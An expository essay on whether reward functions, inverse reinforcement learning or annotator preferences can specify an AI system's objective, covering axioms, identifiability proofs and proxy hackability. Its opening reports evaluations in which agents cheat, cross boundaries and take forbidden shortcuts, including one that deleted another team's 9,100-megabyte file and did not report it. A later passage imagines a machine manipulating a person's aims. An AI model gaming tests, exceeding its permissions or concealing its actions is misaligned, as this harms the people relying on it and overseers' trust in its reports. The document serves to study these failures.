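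These figures show that companies' current training methods don't inevitably produce frequent cheating, but they don't show what the models that cheat are trying to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. It may have been pursuing a good score, but it could equally have been trying to free space with too little care for anyone else.

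A low rate of dishonesty also doesn't show why a model is behaving well. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in only 9% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and someone who saw only those runs might have thought it fairly trustworthy. A model that recognises a test for cheating can likewise behave well because it believes that the grader rewards honesty. To tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is honest to serve its developers or to satisfy a grader, researchers would have to change its beliefs about the grader and test it again.

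Models can break rules at similar rates but reason about them differently. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, checked whether models took forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tests without being prompted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models tested did so, and that when asked afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Such written reasoning is useful evidence, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

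The same models can also cheat at very different rates depending on what they have just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round when they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted and had no record of what their teammates had done. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A reward-seeking model would behave this way, since an accepted cheat shows what the checker lets through, but so would a model that copies its teammates or one that takes the accepted cheat as a sign that cheating is allowed.

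Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. An agent that aimed only to pass would be unlikely to copy a cheat it had just seen fail. Vaid also found that when given a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen only an empty record. Imitation and a lasting change in what the agents took to be normal could explain much of this, and neither requires a desire for reward.

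## Whether a reward function can state every objective

In CoinRun, the reward function matched the intended objective exactly, yet training produced a program that ran past the coin. A designer may instead know what she wants but find no reward function that expresses it. If Sutton's reward hypothesis is true, this never happens with anything we would call a goal. Bowling and colleagues formalized the hypothesis and proved a theorem about which goals a reward function can capture.

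### Goals as preferences

A goal can be defined without mentioning reward. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, such as everything a self-driving taxi detects and does on one trip. A goal consists of the designer's preferences between histories, and between gambles on histories, because she can rarely be sure how a trip will go. She prefers one policy to another if, from some point onwards, she always prefers the gamble it produces to the gamble the other produces.

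A reward function captures a goal if ranking policies by their expected total reward gives the same order as ranking them by the goal. The reward must also be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. Without that restriction the task is easier, because a designer could reward each step by how much it improved the history so far, but calculating that reward might require remembering the entire history.

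The theorem is that a Markov reward function, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can capture a goal if and only if the preferences that define the goal satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth and have published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

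### The five axioms

Completeness means that for any two histories or gambles, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent. A hospital that wants its transplant system to be both fair and efficient violates this axiom if it has no view on how much efficiency it would give up for a given gain in fairness.

Transitivity, which the Bradley–Terry model also assumes, rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose a program must follow the majority of a three-member committee. If the members rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

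Independence requires that if the designer prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both options carry the same chance of giving her a third outcome, C, instead. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend this by imagining that a coin has landed but nobody has looked at it. If it came up heads, she gets C whatever she chooses, so she may as well choose as if it came up tails, which means choosing A.

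Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can break independence. Suppose a delivery firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while using no more than 10 litres of fuel a day on average. Route A delivers 50 parcels on 10 litres and route B delivers 80 on 12, so the firm has to choose A. Then suppose there is an even chance each day that the van must take route C instead, which delivers 20 parcels on 6 litres. Planning on A now averages 35 parcels and 8 litres, while planning on B averages 50 parcels and 9 litres. Both plans are within the limit, so the firm now prefers B. The switch is reasonable because the days on route C leave more fuel for the others.

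Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a taxi arriving in 20 minutes, B is it arriving in 30 minutes, and C is a fatal crash. For a designer who puts safety strictly first, no such gamble exists, because she prefers B to A if A carries any risk of a crash, and A to B if it carries none. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that a single number cannot represent this preference. If each minute saved earns 1 point and a crash loses a million, a taxi that maximises reward will accept a crash risk of almost one in 100,000 to save ten minutes. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero.

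Few people put safety strictly first in this sense, since most will accept the risk of driving to a shop for milk. A taxi that did would consider speed only when two options were exactly equally safe, and might never leave the depot. Most passengers' goals probably satisfy continuity, even if they would not like to see how much safety they trade for speed.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns a step t that comes before either of two continuations, A and B. Putting t first must multiply the difference in value between A and B by a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, that doesn't depend on A or B. When γ(t) is 1, the designer is indifferent between a coin toss that gives "t then A" or B and one that gives "t then B" or A. In both tosses t happens half the time, and she doesn't mind which continuation it delays.

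A family that never wants the same dinner two days in a row violates this axiom. Suppose it likes pasta at least as much as rice when there was no earlier dinner. By the axiom, it must also like pasta at least as much as rice the day after eating pasta, but on that day it prefers rice. If it prefers rice to begin with, the same contradiction arises the day after eating rice.

Risk aversion can cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe someone who prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Whether she should take the next gamble may depend on how much she has already won, but a Markov reward does not depend on past winnings.

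When a goal does satisfy all five axioms, the value u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

If γ is the same at every step, this is the ordinary discounted return.

### Tasks with no reward function

Two years before that theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues approached the question through behaviour in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning program for which she writes a reward function. Alice can define the task by listing the policies she finds acceptable, ranking policies from great to terrible, or ranking trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. She can express more with a ranking than by naming a goal. For example, on a grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal" doesn't distinguish a program that never moves from one that walks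 into the fire.

Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three kinds of task includes cases no Markov reward function can capture. The smallest has only two states and two actions. Suppose a trolley alternates between two junctions and can turn left or right at each without affecting where it goes next. Alice will accept a trolley that always turns left or one that always turns right, but not one that turns left at one junction and right at the other.

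If always turning left and always turning right both earn the highest possible return, then left and right are both best actions at each junction. The policies that turn the trolley left at one junction and right at the other are therefore optimal too.

Alice cannot escape this by letting one acceptable policy score higher than the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, visits to the first junction have a total weight of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, and visits to the second about 4.74. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards at the two junctions, then

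G(left, left) = 5.26 R₁(left) + 4.74 R₂(left)

G(right, right) = 5.26 R₁(right) + 4.74 R₂(right)

The returns of the two mixed policies contain the same four terms, paired differently, so

G(left, left) + G(right, right) = G(left, right) + G(right, left)

So no numbers she chooses can make both acceptable policies score higher than both mixed ones. In Abel and colleagues' version, the acceptable policies take opposite actions in the two states, which is the same problem with the action labels swapped in one state.

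Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to their fifth axiom, because the correct turn at one junction depends on which way the trolley turned at the other. The designer can fix this by including the trolley's last turn in its state and giving a reward of 1 whenever it repeats that turn. Only the two acceptable policies will then keep receiving reward.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, found a remedy that needs no memory, which is to use several rewards and set a minimum total for each. Adapted to the trolley, it gives a point for turning right at the first junction or left at the second. Always turning left then totals 4.74 and always turning right 5.26, while the mixed policies total 0 and 10. Alice can exclude the mixed policies by accepting only totals between 2 and 8. Telling Bob to maximise the total would not work, because one of the mixed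 policies has the highest total.

Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give a natural example, the instruction that a robot should always be *able* to return to its starting point. A designer who knows the building can list the places the robot couldn't return from and penalise entering them. But the list will be wrong for the next building, and engineers often use reinforcement learning because they don't know the environment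 in advance.

These limits matter most for systems that collect small rewards over a long series of steps. In ordinary RLHF, a whole answer counts as one action, so the grader can consider how its beginning fits with its end. Designers can also specify objectives with something other than a Markov reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including formal logic that describes the order of events.

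### Values with no common measure

Giving the system a longer memory does not help when the goal violates completeness. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. There may be no common scale for comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with a breakfast. A reward function scores everything on one scale, so it can express only goals for which such a scale exists.

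Someone who cannot choose between two options is not necessarily indifferent between them, so two equal numbers may not represent the preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Suppose he learns that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought. If the two options had been exactly equal, this would decide the choice in favour of going, but the choice would surely be as hard as before. Equal numbers cannot represent this, because any increase in one of them makes it the larger.

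Some philosophers think that either one of the student's options is better or they are exactly equal, and the student just doesn't know which is true. Wang disagrees, arguing that the choice would stay hard even if the student could foresee every consequence. If those philosophers are right, a correct pair of numbers exists, but the designer still can't find it by asking the student.

Vamplew and colleagues would give a program a vector of rewards, one for each objective. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues accept this but point out that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose a planner can give two villages 10 and 0 buses a day, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4. With a weight of w on the first village and 1 − w on the second, these options score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores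 at least 5, so no weighting selects the only option that serves both villages. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises a related worry, that in a weighted sum a high enough score for helpfulness can make up for a severe breach of safety.

The trouble in the bus example comes from adding the two figures, not from ending with one number. A planner who scores whole timetables can use the smaller figure as the reward, and the 4-and-4 timetable wins. Rewarding the smaller figure is harder when rewards arrive one bus at a time, because the best village to serve next depends on which has had fewer buses so far. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward function can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of those rewards.

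Vectors do not automatically allow for hard choices either. Shakerinava and colleagues keep completeness and drop continuity, which leads to vectors compared in dictionary order, where the second number counts only if the first numbers are equal. This can express a strict priority for safety, but it still ranks every pair of options, including the student's.

Wang suggests using several reward models with slightly different weights, and treating a choice as hard when they rank the options differently. Suppose option A scores 6 on one value and 4 on another, while option B scores 4 and 6. A model that puts 60% of the weight on the first value ranks A higher, by 5.2 to 4.8, and a model that puts 40% on it ranks B higher by the same margin. The rankings still differ if A's first score rises to 6.1, just as a small improvement didn't help the student.

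However its objectives are represented, the system eventually has to act. The student must leave or stay, and a self-driving car cannot ask its passenger to settle every difficult trade-off in the middle of a junction. A program with several rewards therefore needs a further rule for choosing between them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that written principles leave the same gap, because a system must still decide which principle takes priority.

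This reply is right about action, but it does not justify assuming that preferences are complete. If the student tosses a coin and joins the Free French, a reward function that gives joining the higher number would reproduce his choice but misrepresent his values, since he never thought joining was better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the same objection to the comparisons used to train AI systems, which usually require people to pick one of the options.

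Keeping the values separate can at least show people where a decision is needed. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers. They recorded the deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances under each rule. They discarded any rule that another beat on all three measures, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. If the researchers had begun with a single score, they would have made that choice themselves when they set the weights.

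### Paying for each desired action

A designer can make the reward hypothesis true of almost any behaviour by specifying the action she wants in every state, then giving a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other. A policy can receive at most 1 per step, and it receives that at every step only if it always takes the specified action. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward function can always express a task that is just a fixed policy of this kind.

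This does not conflict with the trolley example. Alice could reward every left turn, or every right turn, but she wanted a reward function that accepted both policies and no others. The method also requires a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Someone who wants a program to play rock, paper and scissors equally often would have to reward all three equally, and a program that always played rock would then receive just as much reward.

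Even where the encoding works, it is a poor guide for a learner that makes mistakes. A taxi loses the same one point whether it takes the wrong lane or runs a red light. Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies, because training seldom finds the best policy and the reward has to distinguish between the others.

The greater drawback is that the designer must already know what the program should do. To train a chess program this way, she would need to know the best move in every position, and the program could then look it up. A reward for winning, like AlphaZero's, leaves the program to discover the moves. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour because an intelligent system would then have little to do except carry out the policy that defines its goal.

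Even the reward for winning depends on the designer's earlier decision that the agent should win, since a reward of 1 for losing is just as easy to write. The most general method available, an algorithm by Bowling and colleagues, also depends on the designer's decisions. It constructs a reward function for any goal that satisfies their axioms, but it takes the designer's preferences as input. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe a simple version of the procedure that gives the best outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. Suppose these outcomes are trips of 20 and 60 minutes. If the designer is indifferent between a certain 30-minute trip and a gamble with a 70% chance of the 20-minute trip and a 30% chance of the 60-minute trip, the 30-minute trip gets a value of 0.7.

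The number 0.7 is only a record of her answer. Abel and Ho compare rewards to words, which must refer to something before they mean anything. A reward of 7 means nothing until one knows which preferences it helps to represent, and multiplying every reward by ten would leave the goal unchanged. Abel and colleagues treat reward as Alice's way of conveying to Bob a task she has already chosen. Expressing a goal through rewards can be difficult, and for some goals impossible, but it does not supply the goal. If a second designer gave the opposite answers about the taxi, the same algorithm would produce a reward function for slow trips, and the mathematics would not favour either designer.

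## Whether the objective can be inferred from human behaviour or feedback

The taxi designer had to compare gambles before an algorithm could produce a reward function for her. Few people could answer thousands of such questions consistently, so researchers have tried to infer what people want from what they already do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program searches for a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour. If only one reward function could explain it, a trainer could obtain an objective without stating one.

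### From routes to rewards

Suppose a company wants to recommend driving routes. Its engineers list features that might matter, such as minutes, tolls and motorways, and give each a provisional weight. A program predicts which routes a driver with those weights would take and compares them with real trips. If the predicted routes include 8 kilometres of motorway on average and the real trips include only 3, the program lowers the weight on motorways. It repeats this until the averages match.

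*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that an early inverse reinforcement learning program, trained on taxi trips in Pittsburgh, correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes outside its training data. Google Maps later applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips and improved its global route quality by 16 to 24%.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the general problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that it has too many solutions. If every action in every situation earns the same reward, all behaviour is optimal. A reward of zero for everything therefore explains a driver who goes straight home as well as it explains one who keeps circling a roundabout. To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell looked for a reward function under which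 the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also favoured reward functions that are zero in most states. These rules are sensible, but the driver's behaviour is not evidence for them over other rules.

An observer can exclude the constant reward by assuming that people choose noisily, taking better options more often than worse ones. The usual version of this assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action a proportional to

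exp(β × Q(a))

where Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking a, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If all rewards are equal, the formula predicts that she chooses at random, so a driver who takes the same road every morning is evidence against a constant reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this kind of model to correct the impression that rewards are never identifiable.

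An observer still cannot tell some reward functions apart. A well-designed bonus for touching the ball leaves a football program's best policy unchanged, and a bonus of the same kind in a person's reward would not show in her behaviour. Suppose a woman walks to work by turning left at a corner and crossing a square. One reward function gives her 1 for reaching the office. Another also gives her 5 for turning left and takes away 5 when she leaves the square. Without discounting, the 5s cancel, so both give every walk to the office the same total. Then the council reroutes the street, and turning left leads back to her house. Under the first reward function she would now turn right, but under the second she would keep turning left, because she would gain 5 each time and never lose it.

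Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can recover a person's reward function, except for an added constant, by watching her in two environments that work differently enough. But the proof assumes that the observer already knows how she makes choices.

### One choice, three explanations

People forget things, misjudge odds and procrastinate. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn from a person's behaviour when the observer must infer both what she wants and how rational she is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all her biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

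Suppose Mina takes tea when she could have had coffee. At least three pairs fit.

| How Mina chooses | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What she takes | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Always takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

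Watching Mina for longer doesn't help. If she takes coffee on Tuesday, the second explanation needs only a higher reward for tea on Tuesdays, and the third needs only a routine that includes coffee on Tuesdays. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Their result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more behaviour cannot identify the reward.

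Guessing the objective wrongly can lead to a large loss. If rewards range from −1 to 1, an assistant that always brings tea could lose 2 compared with the best choice, because tea might be worth −1 and coffee 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them limits its expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem implying that, without assumptions about the planner, no strategy can guarantee a loss of less than half the worst possible loss.

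Surely nobody is perfectly anti-rational, but that conclusion rests on what people already believe about one another, not on Mina's behaviour. A person who always chose the worst option would soon die only if she wanted to live. The anti-rational Mina has her wishes reversed, so she wants to starve but eats at every meal.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less peculiar example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. She may instead be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him with a big win, since his confidence suggests that he holds the tens. Calling is rational in both cases, though she wants to win the hand in one and lose it in the other. To tell which she wants, an observer could watch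 her in a game where she has seen Bob's cards, but would then have to assume that she plays to get what she wants.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this remedy by measuring simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any explanation of Mina's behaviour has to contain enough information to generate that behaviour. The explanation on which she has no preferences adds little more than a reward of zero. In another short explanation, she always chooses the highest immediate reward, and the reward function assigns 1 to whatever she in fact does. This is the same trick as rewarding a program for each desired action. Some of the shortest explanations therefore reveal nothing about what Mina wants.

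Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person is longer than one that only predicts her behaviour, because it must also separate her mistakes from her tastes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone predicting purchases needs to know the size of this effect, but not whether it is a mistake.

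They do not prove this second step, and it has a gap, because brains may contain something like wants, along with a rough procedure for satisfying them. The shortest program for Mina's behaviour might then describe her wants, much as the shortest account of the planets' movements includes a law of gravity, and someone searching for the simplest program would find them.

Even so, simplicity would not settle whether she wants something or wants to avoid it. Turning every reward in the sensible account into a penalty, and every search for the highest value into a search for the lowest, leaves the program almost exactly the same length. Which version is slightly shorter could depend on the programming language.

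### Assumptions that narrow the field

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about a person's reward or planner that observation alone cannot establish. Examples are that people are at least roughly rational, or that being swayed by random digits is a bias. They see this as an instance of the is-ought gap, the claim that facts alone do not entail what ought to be done. People routinely judge one another's wishes and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to people sharing many of these assumptions.

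Even a modest assumption can rule out a great deal. Requiring that β not be negative in the Boltzmann formula, for example, eliminates the anti-rational Mina. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved that stronger assumptions let an observer learn more about someone who is still discovering what she likes, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, he can learn which choice is best for her, but he has no guarantee of learning how much better it is. If he assumes that her choices eventually follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β, he can also learn how much she prefers one choice to another.

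Those sizes depend on the β he assumes. If she chooses thrillers over comedies 73% of the time, a β of 1 implies that a thriller is worth 1 more to her than a comedy, and a β of 2 implies that it is worth only 0.5 more. With a β of −1, the same choices would imply that she prefers comedies.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that any simple model of human choice will be somewhat wrong. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that they often don't. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of the person caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Better psychology can therefore improve the inference, even if the model is never perfect.

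Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that this might work if the program models the person as close to optimal. The method also relies on each person having the same bias across many tasks, which the paper calls a very strong assumption. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people behave from cases where their rewards are already known. This replaces a guess about human psychology with examples, but someone must already know what the people in those examples wanted.

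*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), by a co-author of the theorem, describes the optimistic possibility that a few labelled examples of biases and preferences might enable a program to make sense of psychology papers and novels, and to learn the rest from them. Without the labels, those texts are only more human behaviour to explain. The pessimistic possibility is that biases and preferences are too mixed up in the brain for a few examples to separate. Armstrong has argued that the effect of irrelevant digits on prices is formally very close to a taste.

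Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If a man smokes but would approve of a helper who hid his cigarettes, the difference may point to a bias. This is a good way to find where someone's behaviour is a doubtful guide, but it doesn't determine whether to trust the behaviour or the approval. A man who listens to pop songs but says he approves of opera may lack the patience for opera, or he may just want to impress people.

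### What annotators fail to notice

RLHF asks people to choose between answers, so it has to infer a reward from their choices as well. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studied what happens when annotators notice some differences more easily than others. In this model, the log-odds of choosing A over B, meaning the logarithm of the odds, are

η + β × (R(A) − R(B))

Here R is the value an annotator would give an answer after considering everything relevant, β is how much attention the annotator pays to this particular difference, and η is any general bias, such as a preference for familiar formats. The standard Bradley–Terry method leaves out η and assumes β is the same for every pair.

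In one of Xing's examples, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, but annotators see B's advantage over C much more easily than A's advantage over either. They might prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the Bradley–Terry scores put B first, and hiring more annotators would not correct the ranking.

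Xing also proved that any set of scores can fit the annotators' choices if η can vary between pairs. The 60% preference for A over B could occur even if B is better, because annotators may lean towards A for its format. An even split could mean that the two answers are equally good or that one has a flaw that hardly anyone spots. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to determine which answer is better.

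Xing found a cyclic pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The pattern was too large to be sampling noise, and no single set of scores can represent it. Limited attention, Xing's explanation, would produce such a pattern, but so would pooling the votes of people who want different things, as with the three-member committee. The votes are therefore better evidence that the Bradley–Terry model fails than that limited attention is the reason.

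### Maximising an inferred reward

A slightly wrong reward function may predict people's behaviour well and still be a bad thing to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a system's score on a proxy, an imperfect substitute for the true reward, could never make the true result worse. They call the two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

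J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, while the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If a policy is just a list of rooms to clean, the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, because a policy that scores higher on the proxy does so by at least 1, and the kitchen can change the difference in true reward by at most 1.

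The guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 against 0.9), but the second has the higher true value (1.9 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is trivial. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each state. If neither reward is trivial and the two sums don't always rise and fall together, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

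The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and Markov rewards. It still holds when restricted to policies that score nearly the best possible on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, like the lists of rooms, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Keeping a language model close to its starting point during RLHF doesn't avoid the theorem, since small changes are enough to produce a reversal, but it can limit how much the true reward falls.

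A hackable proxy may never cause harm. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that training would never encounter. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that stops climate change, even though its proxy would badly undervalue one. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety, but experiments are needed to find out how often failures occur. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before releasing it.

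The example of the woman who walks to work shows how a proxy can become hackable without anyone changing it. Before the street is rerouted, the reward function with the extra 5s ranks her walks correctly, so maximising it is safe. After the rerouting, she would maximise it by going round in circles.

A system that optimises an inferred reward may also be able to change the person it serves. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that can either leave someone alone or make her pursue a new aim, through manipulative advertising or more drastic means. If the machine assigns even a small probability to her new behaviour expressing what she wants, and the new aim is easy enough to satisfy, changing her may have the higher expected reward. The machine could then make the same mistake as a planner who judges Skinner's community by surveying its contented inhabitants. The designer needs another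 normative assumption to object that the person's earlier wishes are the ones that count.

### What the modeller adds

A modeller can infer an objective quite precisely from behaviour after assuming part of the explanation. Route planners, for example, assume that drivers roughly know the roads, then infer what those drivers want from a trip. In a professional tennis study described by Rawat and Rust, the researchers instead assumed that a server wants to win the game, and used the serves to infer what each player believed about the chances of success in each direction.

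*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for inferring preferences and decision-making flaws together, in this case from language models' choices in repeated games. The method assigns a probability to each combination, so uncertainty about the flaws carries over into the estimated preferences. But the researchers choose which preferences and flaws to consider, and how probable to consider each one before seeing the data.

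Sometimes those choices determine what the system does. Suppose an engineer is building an assistant for a man who gambles most evenings. The man's records might show that he bets more after a near miss and less when his wife is at home, and a program could use them to predict tomorrow's stake to within a pound. The engineer still has to decide whether the man wants to bet or whether betting gets in the way of what he wants, and so whether the assistant should find him better odds or block the website.

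## Whether being reinforced or preferred makes an objective right

The engineer building the gambler's assistant could avoid deciding what is good for the man by giving him whatever he chooses. A company that trains a chatbot on annotators' choices does something similar. Suppose 80% of its annotators pick answer A over answer B. The company might reason like this:

1. 80% of the annotators chose A over B.
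2. A reward model fitted to those choices scores A about 1.39 higher than B.
3. Therefore, the system ought to produce A.

The score can be calculated from the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, but the conclusion doesn't follow from either, because the choices and the score are facts about what people did and the conclusion is about what a system ought to do. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from the first kind of claim to the second without explaining how.

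Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, give the cruder example of inferring that not telling the truth is ethical because few people tell the truth. The inference would fail even if lying were ethical, since the premise is only about how common honesty is. They also address a logical trick for validly inferring a sentence that contains a moral word: "few people tell the truth" implies "either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical". But the first half is enough to make the whole sentence true, so the conclusion doesn't show whether deception is ethical.

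The company can make its argument valid by adding the premise that the system ought to produce whatever most annotators choose. The argument then depends on whether that premise is true, and collecting more annotator choices would not show that it is.

Someone who chooses A over B may not be expressing the view that A is better. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's preferences depended on what they believed the system could do. Suppose a robot can take a short path along a ledge or a longer one across a field. Someone who expects it to steer perfectly will choose the ledge, and someone who knows that it wobbles will choose the field, though both want it to arrive quickly and undamaged. If the robot is trained on the first person's choice, it may fall off the ledge.

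### Following what people prefer

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, consider the general form of the missing premise, that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values people are observed to have. They reject it because most people cheat a little, and because whole societies have practised and condoned slavery and racism. Trainers could keep such behaviour out of the data, but then the machine's norms would come from the trainers' own principles, which they should state and defend.

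Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from people who wrote to it on Twitter. Some sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Kim and colleagues point out that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. The wheelchair learned good behavior because its designers had chosen well-behaved pedestrians for it to copy.

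These objections work better against imitation than against RLHF, which is based on what people say they want from a machine. An annotator who pads his expenses may still prefer an assistant that refuses to help other people pad theirs. Kim and colleagues (2018) call the premise self-defeating, because people don't want the values they observe in others. But a machine could respect that wish by behaving better than the people around it. The example of slavery is harder to answer. Annotators in a slave-owning society might prefer answers that help to catch runaways, and the premise implies that the machine ought to give those answers.

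Counting more people's preferences doesn't settle whether an objective is right. The Moral Machine, a website run by the MIT Media Lab, has collected over 30 million answers from more than 180 countries about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. One group of researchers proposed combining such answers with a voting rule. Kim and colleagues object to the assumption that the option with the most points is the right one. They note that a Pennsylvania convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote, a decision they date to 1838. They also argue that designers can't avoid the problem by leaving race out of the scenarios, because doing so is itself an ethical choice and makes the results a less accurate record of what people prefer.

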